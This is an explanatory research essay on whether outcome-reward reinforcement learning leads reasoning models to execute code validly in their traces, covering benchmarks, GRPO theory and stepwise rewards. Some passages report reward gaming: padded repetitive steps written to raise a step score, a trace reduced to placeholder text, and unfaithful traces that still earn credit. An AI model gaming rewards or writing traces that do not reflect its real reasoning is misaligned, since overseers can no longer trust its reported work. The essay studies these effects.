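# Do reasoning models trained with outcome rewards execute code correctly in their reasoning traces?

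## Predicting what a program does, and what makes a reasoning trace valid

Output prediction is the task of stating what a program returns for a given input without running it. Programmers do this in their heads when they read a function, and researchers use it to test large language models. Some of these are reasoning models, which developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When the question is about code, the model usually steps through the program in its trace, writing down the variables' values as they change until the function returns.

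Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards. One reward checked accuracy, by matching the answer or executing the code, and another checked that the output followed a required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked reasoning to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes more stages of training for the next model, DeepSeek-R1. The company started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on selected outputs, and then applied reinforcement learning again, this time also aiming at helpfulness and harmlessness.

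An accuracy reward of this kind gives the same credit to a careful simulation of a program and a muddled one that reaches the right value. It is therefore an open question whether models trained with it execute code correctly in their traces or only arrive at correct outputs.

### CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, gave output prediction the form that later work has followed. Their benchmark contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. They had Code Llama 34B, an open code model, write about 102,000 candidate functions around 69 methods of Python's string, dictionary and list types, and ran the functions to obtain the true outputs. They excluded functions that used floating-point arithmetic, imports or randomness, had side effects, or ran for more than two seconds. They aimed to keep only problems that a good programmer could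 solve in about a minute without notes. To score a model's answer, they put it into a Python assertion that the function returns that answer for the given input, and count it as correct if the assertion passes.

One of the functions removes every trailing "a" from a string, then every trailing "e". For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, answered "xxxx", which is what the function would return if the two steps ran in the opposite order. Overall, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and about 82% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

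*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) adopted the same setup and scoring for the code execution part of a wider benchmark, but used programs that people had written. From roughly 2,000 correct solutions to problems on the contest site LeetCode, Jain and colleagues removed those with complex arithmetic or very many execution steps and kept 479 samples from 85 problems. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so an evaluator can restrict the test to problems newer than a model's training data, which is useful because a remembered answer can't be told apart from a computed one. One DeepSeek model of the time did much worse on problems that appeared after its release, in both code execution and code writing, and Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that the older problems had been in its training data. The benchmark also contains a similarly named task, test output prediction,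 which does not involve executing code because the model receives the problem in words, without a program.

By 2026, the original CRUXEval questions no longer separated strong models. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that models score near the ceiling on them but much lower when the inputs change. Its experiments therefore use 7,450 items that keep the original programs but replace the published inputs with altered ones of the same types. The drop may mean that models remember the published input-output pairs, though the new inputs may also be harder to work through.

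Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, with 318 of the cases coming from LiveCodeBench's hard problems. They asked four questions about each case. Two ask for the final output, one for an input that produces a short run and one for an input that produces a longer run. The other two ask for the program state, meaning the values of the variables, at a checkpoint inside a loop and immediately after the loop ends. The models had no tools and could not run code. With reasoning set to high, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

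| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 46.2% on short runs and 7.8% on states inside the loop when its reasoning was set to the lowest level. Much of its performance evidently depends on the long trace or the computation that goes with it.

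The decline from left to right is harder to interpret. A longer input changes the branches and values as well as the number of steps, and the state questions add a modified program and a structured answer format, so Chen and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to run length or to a failure of state tracking. The state questions ask for a state as the final answer, which a model could get right after a faulty trace, just as it could with an output. Finding out whether it did requires checking the trace itself.

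### Correct, valid, faithful, visible

A small function shows what a score on the output leaves open.

```python
def f(nums):
    m = 0
    for x in nums:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The function returns the largest element of any list that contains a positive number. For [3, 1, 4, 2], the variable m is 3, 3, 4 and 4 after the successive elements, so the function returns 4. Suppose a model writes a trace that wrongly treats 1 as greater than 3 and sets m to 1 at the second element. The remaining steps follow correctly from that value, because 4 is greater than 1, so m becomes 4, and 2 is not greater than 4, so m stays 4. The trace lists the values of m as 3, 1, 4 and 4, and its answer is still 4.

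That answer is correct, so CRUXEval would count it as a success and an outcome reward would give it full credit. Step accuracy, the share of claimed intermediate states that match the real run, is 3/4.

Validity is a property of the steps in a trace, separate from the correctness of its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines a trace as valid when its steps are locally correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. For code, the claimed values and branches must match the real run, and the answer must follow from them. The trace with 3, 1, 4, 4 fails because of a single false comparison. A trace could also fail on consistency alone, for instance by listing 3, 3, 4, 4 and then concluding that the function returns 3.

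These two requirements are easy to confuse. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for ignoring logical consistency and what happens during execution, and gives a correct output after a wrong prediction of the run as an example of inconsistency. That criticism is often fair, but in the trace above the answer does follow from the wrong steps, because if m were 1 after the second element, the function would return 4. The trace is coherent but invalid, and only comparing it with the real run reveals the error.

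Code suits the study of reasoning because that comparison is easy to automate. Gu and colleagues pointed out that every step of an output prediction corresponds to an operation with a known true result, so an evaluator can find exactly where the prediction fails. The Python interpreter, which runs the code, can record the value of m after every pass through the loop, and a script can compare that record with the trace. Few other domains allow this. In mathematics, a calculator can check the arithmetic, but checking whether each line of an argument follows from the one before usually takes a judge. Nwadike and colleagues point to a large collection of step-by-step correctness labels for competition problems, and they treat judging against a rubric as weaker evidence than a mechanical check.

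Comparing a trace with a real run works only if the program is deterministic, because otherwise there is no single true run to compare with. For example, *ExecVerify* (2026) presents a method for training models with rewards on intermediate steps, and one of its tests uses code that calls external libraries. That test excludes tasks with random numbers or file access, which left 241 tasks. Because a trace is prose, the evaluator must first decide which sentences make a claim about a variable and which moment of the run each claim refers to. Some sound traces make few such claims. A model that recognises the function as a search for the largest element and answers 4 has reasoned correctly without stating any intermediate values, so its step accuracy can't be measured.

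Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. A valid trace can be unfaithful. For example, a model might settle on 4 when it first reads the list, then write out 3, 3, 4, 4 without relying on those values. The trace 3, 1, 4, 4 is invalid, but it is faithful if the model really did carry the value 1 forward from the second element.

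The text of a reasoning trace doesn't show whether the model relied on it, so researchers look for signs in the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several. A model may defend the same answer to two contradictory questions with different arguments, shift its answer to fit a hint in the prompt, or write steps that contradict its conclusion. Researchers also change the trace itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when an important step changes, the model probably wasn't using that step.

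When researchers apply this test to code, they learn something only if the value they edit affects the output. Suppose a researcher edits the correct trace so that m is 1 after the second element. Even a model that follows its own trace exactly will still answer 4, because the next element overwrites the edit. If the researcher instead leaves m at 3 after the third element, the answer should change to 3.

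Researchers disagree about how faithful reasoning models' traces are. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that work used only one kind of hint on one set of multiple-choice questions. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is among the sceptics in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* His group trained a model only on correct traces and found that it still sometimes wrote invalid ones, even when its solution was right. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to give models an incentive to be faithful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that much of the sceptical evidence comes from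 smaller, open models and may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

Outsiders can do little to settle the matter for those commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw traces. Anthropic states in its documentation that users see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and that the software can leave out the summary too. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason why users get only summaries from models such as o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it also cited competitive advantage, which the developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted as a wish to stop rivals from training on the traces.

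A summary of a reasoning trace can leave out the trace's errors, so it can't be used to check the steps. "The function keeps the largest element, which is 4" would be a fair summary of the faulty trace, and it contains no error. Researchers who want to score steps therefore depend largely on models with readable traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells those who host gpt-oss to return the raw chain by default, and notes that the company's hosted models do not offer it. For models without readable traces, evaluators can ask for a program state as the answer, as Chen and colleagues did, but this shows only what the model can work out, not how.

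### Operations that discard information hide errors

The false comparison in the example did not change the answer, but a similar error in a different program would have. If a function returns the sum of the list [3, 1, 4, 2], the correct running total is 3, 4, 8, 10. A model that writes that 3 plus 1 is 5 and makes no other mistake gets 3, 5, 9, 11, so its final answer is wrong.

| Program and trace | Claimed states | Answer | Step accuracy |
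|---|---|---|---|
| Largest element, one false comparison | 3, 1, 4, 4 | 4 (correct) | 3/4 |
| Running sum, one false addition | 3, 5, 9, 11 | 11 (wrong) | 1/4 |

Each trace contains one local mistake. In the sum, the mistake makes every later state and the answer wrong, but in the search for the largest element it disappears after one step. So step accuracy depends on the program as well as the model, and low step accuracy does not necessarily mean the model made many separate mistakes.

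Let s be the true state just after the slip, s′ the claimed one, and R the largest element still to come. For the maximum, the remaining steps turn s into max(s, R) and s′ into max(s′, R). If s and s′ differ, these results agree only when R is at least as large as both. In the example, s is 3, s′ is 1 and R is 4, so the final answer is still correct. For the list [4, 1, 3, 2], the same kind of slip, taking 1 to exceed 4, gives s = 4, s′ = 1 and R = 3; the trace runs 4, 1, 3, 3 and the answer is wrong. For the sum, if T is the total of the remaining elements, the results are s + T and s′ + T, which differ whenever s and s′ do. The answer can then be correct only if a second mistake cancels the first, as when the faulty trace later gives 9 plus 2 as 10.

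Software testers know this effect from faulty programs. A test reveals a fault only if it executes the fault, the execution corrupts the program state, and the corrupted state leads to a wrong output. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) studies failed error propagation, in which the state is corrupted but the output is still correct. This requires a collision, meaning that the rest of the program maps two different states to the same result. For example, taking the larger of m and 4 gives 4 whether m is 1 or 3, which is a collision, while adding 4 gives 5 and 7.

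In *Squeeziness*, Clark and Hierons proposed a measure of how prone a program is to collisions, where different inputs give the same output. Squeeziness is the entropy of the inputs minus the entropy of the outputs, where entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, about which value occurs. If m is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, its entropy is 2 bits. Taking the larger of m and 4 always gives 4, so the output has zero entropy and the squeeziness is 2 bits. Adding 4 to m gives four equally likely results, so the squeeziness is zero.

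Patel and colleagues tested the idea on 18 C programs. They planted small faults at different points, ran the faulty versions on random inputs, and measured how often a corrupted state still produced the right output. The share of entropy a program loses had a rank correlation of just over 0.77 with that frequency. Their result applies to traces too, except that a language model may write down a wrong value and then not use it, whereas a computer always carries a corrupted state into the next instruction. In an unfaithful trace, then, even an error in a running sum can fail to reach the answer.

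The functions in a benchmark therefore affect how much its scores reveal about the steps. One CRUXEval function returns "Half Life" if a number lies between 0 and 1000 and is not 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, consistently gave the wrong answer for 6173, while other models sometimes got it right. Since the function has only two possible results, a blind guess would be right half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model made the comparison properly.

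## What a reward on the final answer teaches about the steps

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that converts outcome rewards into changes to the model. For each question the model writes a group of traces with answers, and a program scores every answer. GRPO then gives each trace an advantage, a number that expresses how its score compares with the rest of the group. In the notation of Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the advantage of trace i is

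A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The training step then makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and traces with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

In a group of four traces with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each trace with the right output gets 0.25/0.433 = +0.577 and the wrong one gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.732. The formula does not use the steps. A trace that reaches the right output through a false comparison, like the earlier one for the largest element of a list, gets the same +0.577 as a valid trace, and this credit applies to all of its tokens, including the false comparison. If the fourth trace simulated the program correctly and then miscopied the result, its correct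 steps get the same −1.732 as the copying error.

When all four answers to a question are correct, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model. Once the model always answers a question correctly, that question no longer contributes to training, even if some of the traces are still invalid.

### When the reward still favours valid steps

An outcome reward still favours valid traces on average if they reach the correct answer more often than invalid ones. How much it favours them depends on how often invalid traces reach the correct answer by luck, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces for some question, half of them valid, and 95% of the valid traces earn the reward, while the rest fail for reasons such as a wrongly formatted answer. If 30% of the invalid traces also earn it, 475 valid and 150 invalid traces are rewarded.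 If the next version of the model writes the two kinds in those proportions, its valid share is 475/625, or 76%. If 90% of the invalid traces earn the reward instead, the counts are 475 and 450, and the valid share rises only to 51%.

| Success rate of invalid traces | Valid share after one round | Average GRPO advantage of a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | +0.67 |
| 90% | 51% | +0.09 |

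The last column applies the GRPO formula to the same invented numbers, assuming large groups. Each round of reweighting multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid traces by 95/30 in the upper row and by 95/90 in the lower. If those success rates stayed constant, the model in the lower row would need about 21 rounds to reach 76% valid traces, which the model in the upper row reaches in one round.

In output prediction, invalid traces rarely reach the right answer on a running sum but may reach it half the time on a function with two possible return values. The toy calculation therefore predicts that training on running sums would teach valid execution faster than training on such functions.

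### Evidence from mathematics

Wen and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. Let p be the share of valid traces, α the probability that a valid trace gives a correct answer, and β the same probability for an invalid one. In large groups, the average advantage approaches (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a valid trace and −p(α − β)/σ for an invalid one. When α is greater than β, training makes valid traces more common.

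The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues justify this by noting that pre-training on large amounts of text gives models strong logical habits. They concede that the assumption can fail, because a base model may have a false habit that happens to produce right answers, and training would then strengthen it. Their algebra also applies to features other than validity, so GRPO reinforces any feature of a trace that goes together with correct answers. For example, they replace "valid" and "invalid" with "long" and "short" to explain why R1-Zero's traces grew during training.

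Their experiments responded to a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Models trained with outcome rewards beat their base models when K was 1, but the base models overtook them as K grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' successes were lucky, and proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct. Suppose that only one of the three correct answers in the group of four above has a valid trace. Pass@2 is 1, because any two traces from the group include at least one correct answer, but CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5, because only half of the possible pairs include the valid trace.

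Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training with outcome rewards on mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K than the base model for every K up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which were published after the base model's training data ended. The improvement was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

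Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning, having it read each trace several times. They reported the results under lenient and strict voting rules and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but a language model can still miss errors that an interpreter would catch in a code trace.

In their own training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the start, though slowly. After 180 steps, most answers to the easier training questions were correct, but a substantial fraction of the traces still contained flawed reasoning. By then many groups would have contained only correct answers, so GRPO would have had little signal for improving the traces.

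Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, estimated how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. They sampled 2,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before reinforcement learning and had Claude check the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In one training example, the model had to find the fewest weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It weighed the 1- and 2-gram coins against the other two. The two sides cannot balance even if all the coins are genuine, but the model still gave the correct answer, 2.

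Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct answers that the model gave on test problems after GRPO training. The two checks may have used different problems or different versions of Claude, so training may not account for the whole drop. The direction of the change agrees with Wen and colleagues' theorem.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal changes across 13 published training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using grade-school arithmetic problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% at the first checkpoint to 61.3% at the last. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for one type of error scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, with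 no trend, and the probes for two other types showed no trend either. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the final answer but near chance at the reasoning steps.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes the model's answers but not its internal representation of reasoning errors. Training could still produce more valid traces, since a model could make fewer errors without representing them better. Their probes could also have missed an early change, because their first checkpoint comes after 200 training steps, and Wen and colleagues saw CoT-Pass@K improve within the first 20 steps of their own run. Bangera and Gupta's result covers one small model and one kind of arithmetic.

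### The advantage of a correct step

The theorem about valid traces applies to whole traces, while Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed single steps in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* In their mathematical model, a language model picks one operation from a fixed set at each step, and a verifier checks only the final result. They define the task-advantage ratio of an operation as the probability of final success when the model picks that operation, divided by the probability when it picks another. Training reinforces the operation if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. Their simplified training rule uses only successful attempts, much like the reweighting in the toy calculation.

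Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct sequence with high probability if, at every step, the correct operation has a ratio above 1 by some fixed margin and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. The number of rounds in their proof grows with the square of the trace's length. In one family of problems, the margin is at least (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the chance that a trace still succeeds despite one wrong step. This minimum is 9 when λ is 0.1 and 0.11 when λ is 0.9. Their bound on the number of rounds contains the factor 1 + 1/margin, so with these margins it is about nine times larger when λ is 0.9 than when λ is 0.1.

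Parity problems are much worse. The input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1, and the model must learn which ones to multiply. A wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, and a correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are also correct. For a base model that chooses at random, the margin is 1/2^(d−1), which is 1/512 for ten values and about 1/524,000 for twenty.

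Barzilai and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success. Output prediction also has no hidden part, unlike the parity problem, because the program text specifies each operation. But when a function returns only true or false, a wrong trace can often reach the right answer by luck, as in the parity problem.

The result of training also depends on the starting model, as another of their examples shows. The model receives the number 1 or 2, with equal probability, and then picks 1 or 2 twice. Picking 1 both times always succeeds. Picking 2 both times succeeds only if the given number was 1, and mixed picks always fail. Suppose the untrained model picks 1 with probability p each time. If its first pick is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second must also be 1. If its first pick is 2, it succeeds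 with probability (1 − p)/2. So picking 1 first succeeds more often only if p is greater than 1/3. A model that starts at p = 0.2 succeeds 20% of the time after picking 1 and 40% of the time after picking 2, so training reinforces the worse choice until the model always picks 2 and succeeds half the time. A model that starts with p above 1/3 learns to always pick 1 and succeeds every time.

Barzilai and colleagues' theory describes an idealised model, and they did not test it on a real language model or on code. But it implies that the same algorithm can make correct steps more common in one model and eliminate them in another.

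### Correct plans from invalid traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University applied GRPO to two maze-solving models, and trace validity rose in one and fell in the other. Each model had to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid, writing a trace of the operations of A*, a search algorithm that keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares it has finished with. A checker replayed the operations and rejected any trace that contained an illegal one. The group first trained each model from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct A* traces. One model saw only mazes without loops, and the other saw cave-like mazes that may contain loops. The group then trained both further with GRPO and tested each on its own type of maze.

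| Training mazes | Correct plans before GRPO | Valid traces among these | Correct plans after GRPO | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Cave-like | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all mazes that the cave-like model solved with a valid trace, which fell from about 46% to 39%. The share it solved with an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%, so its whole gain in accuracy came with invalid traces. Validity among its correct plans fell on all five types of maze tested, from 81–93% to 43–52%. Validity rose slightly for the model trained on mazes without loops, so the paper's summary that GRPO brought no improvement in trace validity is too sweeping.

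Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the A* trace of an unrelated one. On cave-like mazes, the model trained this way found a correct plan 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. GRPO then raised this model's accuracy to 98.5%, but none of its traces for correct plans was valid. GRPO's groups contained no valid traces to reinforce, which corresponds to p = 0 in Wen and colleagues' formulas. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the text in a model's traces helps it, rather than the text's meaning.

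An A* trace resembles a code trace because it records how a program's state changes as it runs. But these models learned one fixed algorithm in a formal notation and never read program text, so the results do not directly show how GRPO affects a model that reads and executes a new function.

Swapped traces did much worse in a study of grade-school mathematics. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used synthetic word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on valid traces alone, with no reinforcement learning or outcome reward, on problems that take up to 15 operations. They also tested it on longer problems.

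| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The model never received outcome rewards, so these figures cannot show what such rewards do to traces. They do show that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder, even after perfect supervision. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces behind correct answers contained no arithmetic or formatting error, and nearly all of that half had a step that used the wrong inputs. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' illustrations, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that reads the wrong one still gets the right total. Their checker rejects such a step, but a script that only compared the trace's values with those from a real run would accept it. The same error occurs in code when a step reads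 the wrong variable and that variable happens to hold the same value.

A model trained on swapped traces correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, and a model trained to answer with no trace correctly answered 88%. On problems with 23 operations, both scored about 17%, close to the 15% from always answering 0, while the model trained on valid traces scored 58%. In this setting, valid content in the training traces clearly mattered once the problems were too long to answer without it.

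### Whether the model needs its trace

An outcome reward does not require a model to use its trace at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two scores to examine this. For the first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they cut the trace off after each of its T tokens in turn and force the model to answer. They record the probability p_k that the model gives to its eventual answer after k tokens, and compare it with p_T, the probability after the whole trace:

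CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A CIR near zero means the model was about as sure of its answer before it wrote the trace as after. The other score is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A separate model works out an answer from the trace, with the stated answer removed, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

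Neither score measures validity. SR compares the separate model's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer, so a clearly written trace with a wrong step can score 1. CIR is also high when a model relies heavily on a wrong step.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Both scores increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

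To find out why, the researchers trained the model again on the same tasks, this time to answer directly without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, direct answering was more accurate by about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, reasoning was ahead by 18 points. So the model could learn many of the tasks without a trace, and on those tasks the reward put no pressure on what the trace contained. The most extreme case was a Llama model of similar size on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle. By the end of training, its trace read "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

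None of the 40 tasks listed in the paper's appendix is code execution. The nearest tasks involve manipulating matrices, strings and bits, which is much of what short Python functions do, and results on them were poor. On the matrix manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. A model that learned to predict program outputs this way would write out few program states for an interpreter to check. On hard competition mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

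Yu and colleagues then tried a remedy on eight tasks with scores near zero, including five on matrices and bits. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a few reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 such traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy, which had stalled at about 0.3, finished at roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of traces. This fits Barzilai and colleagues' theory, in which the starting model determines which steps the reward reinforces. DeepSeek also gave R1 examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward also raised both scores, and accuracy stayed about the same.

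Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses a process reward model, a separate model that scores each reasoning step. PROF generates more traces than it needs, discards the correct answers whose steps score worst, and trains on the rest with the usual outcome reward. In the sample where 26.28% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed about 66% of the flawed ones. After training with PROF, 6% of correct test answers had flawed reasoning and average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 51.7%, compared with 8% and 49.9% for GRPO alone.

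Adding the step scores directly to the reward lowered accuracy to 47.3%. The model had learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised its average score. Ye and colleagues tested only mathematics and left coding for future work. For code, a stepwise reward could use the interpreter's record of the program state instead of a learned scorer.

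## Rewarding the answer compared with rewarding each program state

Since 2025, several groups have used GRPO to train models on output prediction. Some reward only the answer, while others also reward the program states that the model writes before the answer. Most started from the open code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which makes their results easier to compare than those of the mathematics studies, although the published numbers do not always agree.

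### A reward for the answer alone

In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) combined supervised training with an outcome reward, and believed they were the first to apply reinforcement learning directly to this task. They first read 50 of a Qwen model's wrong answers on CRUXEval. In 47 of them, the model had described the program correctly but made a mistake while simulating its execution. For example, one function changes a string only while it contains "a" or "A". The input "biec" contains neither, but the model entered the loop anyway and answered "boic".

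To train the small model, Tang and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, write short Python programs around each method of the built-in types, some with nested loops and conditions. They used about 17,000 programs for supervised training and about 19,000 for reinforcement learning. For the supervised stage, QwQ-32B also wrote reasoning traces for the programs, and the small model learned to imitate those that ended in the right answer. The traces covered output prediction and input prediction, in which the model finds an input that produces a given output.

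Selecting traces by their answers has the same weakness as an outcome reward, because a trace with faulty logic can pass the filter. Tang and colleagues concede this but think it is "very rare" because the teacher model is strong. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (Jung, Zhou and Chen, 2025) gives reason to doubt that. It examines traces that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote following the recipe of CodeI/O, an earlier dataset whose makers also checked only the output. One trace reaches the correct output even though its second step lists a wrong permutation of the letters "hrf". OpenAI's o3 checked the reasoning of 200 samples for errors, and the CodeI/O traces scored 73.0% for their intermediate steps, against 87.3% for their final outputs. Jung and colleagues' own traces, for which the same Qwen3 model only had to put a debugger's record of the real run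 into prose, scored 91.5% and 98.3%. Language models did the judging in both cases, so these figures are approximate.

In the reinforcement learning stage, Tang and colleagues' model wrote five responses to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 2, and a wrong answer or a response longer than 4,096 tokens earned 0. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a reward of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 1. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 during training, so the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 90%. At 90%, if the model samples its responses independently, at least 59% of the groups of five contain only correct answers, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

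Tang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with only one of the two stages. They tested all versions on output prediction and on REval, the benchmark from *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*. In REval, a model predicts a variable's value and type after a given line, and which line runs next.

| Training | CRUXEval outputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | REval, variable states | REval, next line |
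|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Supervised only | 75.1% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 65.5% | 61.2% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Both | 85.6% | 81.0% | 67.2% | 51.4% |

Adding the outcome reward to supervised training improved output prediction by 10.5 points on CRUXEval and 22 points on LiveCodeBench, but accuracy on each of the two kinds of questions about the program's run rose by only about 4 points. Some of the gain in output prediction came from keeping responses within the length limit, which has little to do with executing code better. After supervised training, about 35% of responses exceeded that limit, often because the model repeated itself, and reinforcement learning cut that share to 5%.

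The trace was useful, however, unlike on many of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues tested. A variant that had to answer without reasoning scored 53.8% on CRUXEval output prediction, worse than the original model.

### Inserting print statements to check the states

In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reused Tang and colleagues' programs but rewarded the states in the trace as well as the answer. They had GPT-4o add print statements, which they call anchors, after important assignments, after each loop and before the return. Each anchor prints a variable's name and value. GPT-4o was allowed to split a dense line into several to make room for a print, but not to change what the program computes. They then ran the modified program in the Python interpreter and used the printed lines as the true states.

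The model receives the program with its print statements. For each one, it writes brief reasoning and then the line it expects the program to print. After the last one, it reasons once more and gives its answer. For input prediction, it must commit to an input before predicting the printed lines. Wang and colleagues taught the model this format through supervised training on traces from GPT-4o, then applied reinforcement learning.

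They preferred the interpreter to a learned scorer because language models judged program states unreliably. In their test, GPT-4o judged 72.6% of the intermediate states correctly and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 64.8%.

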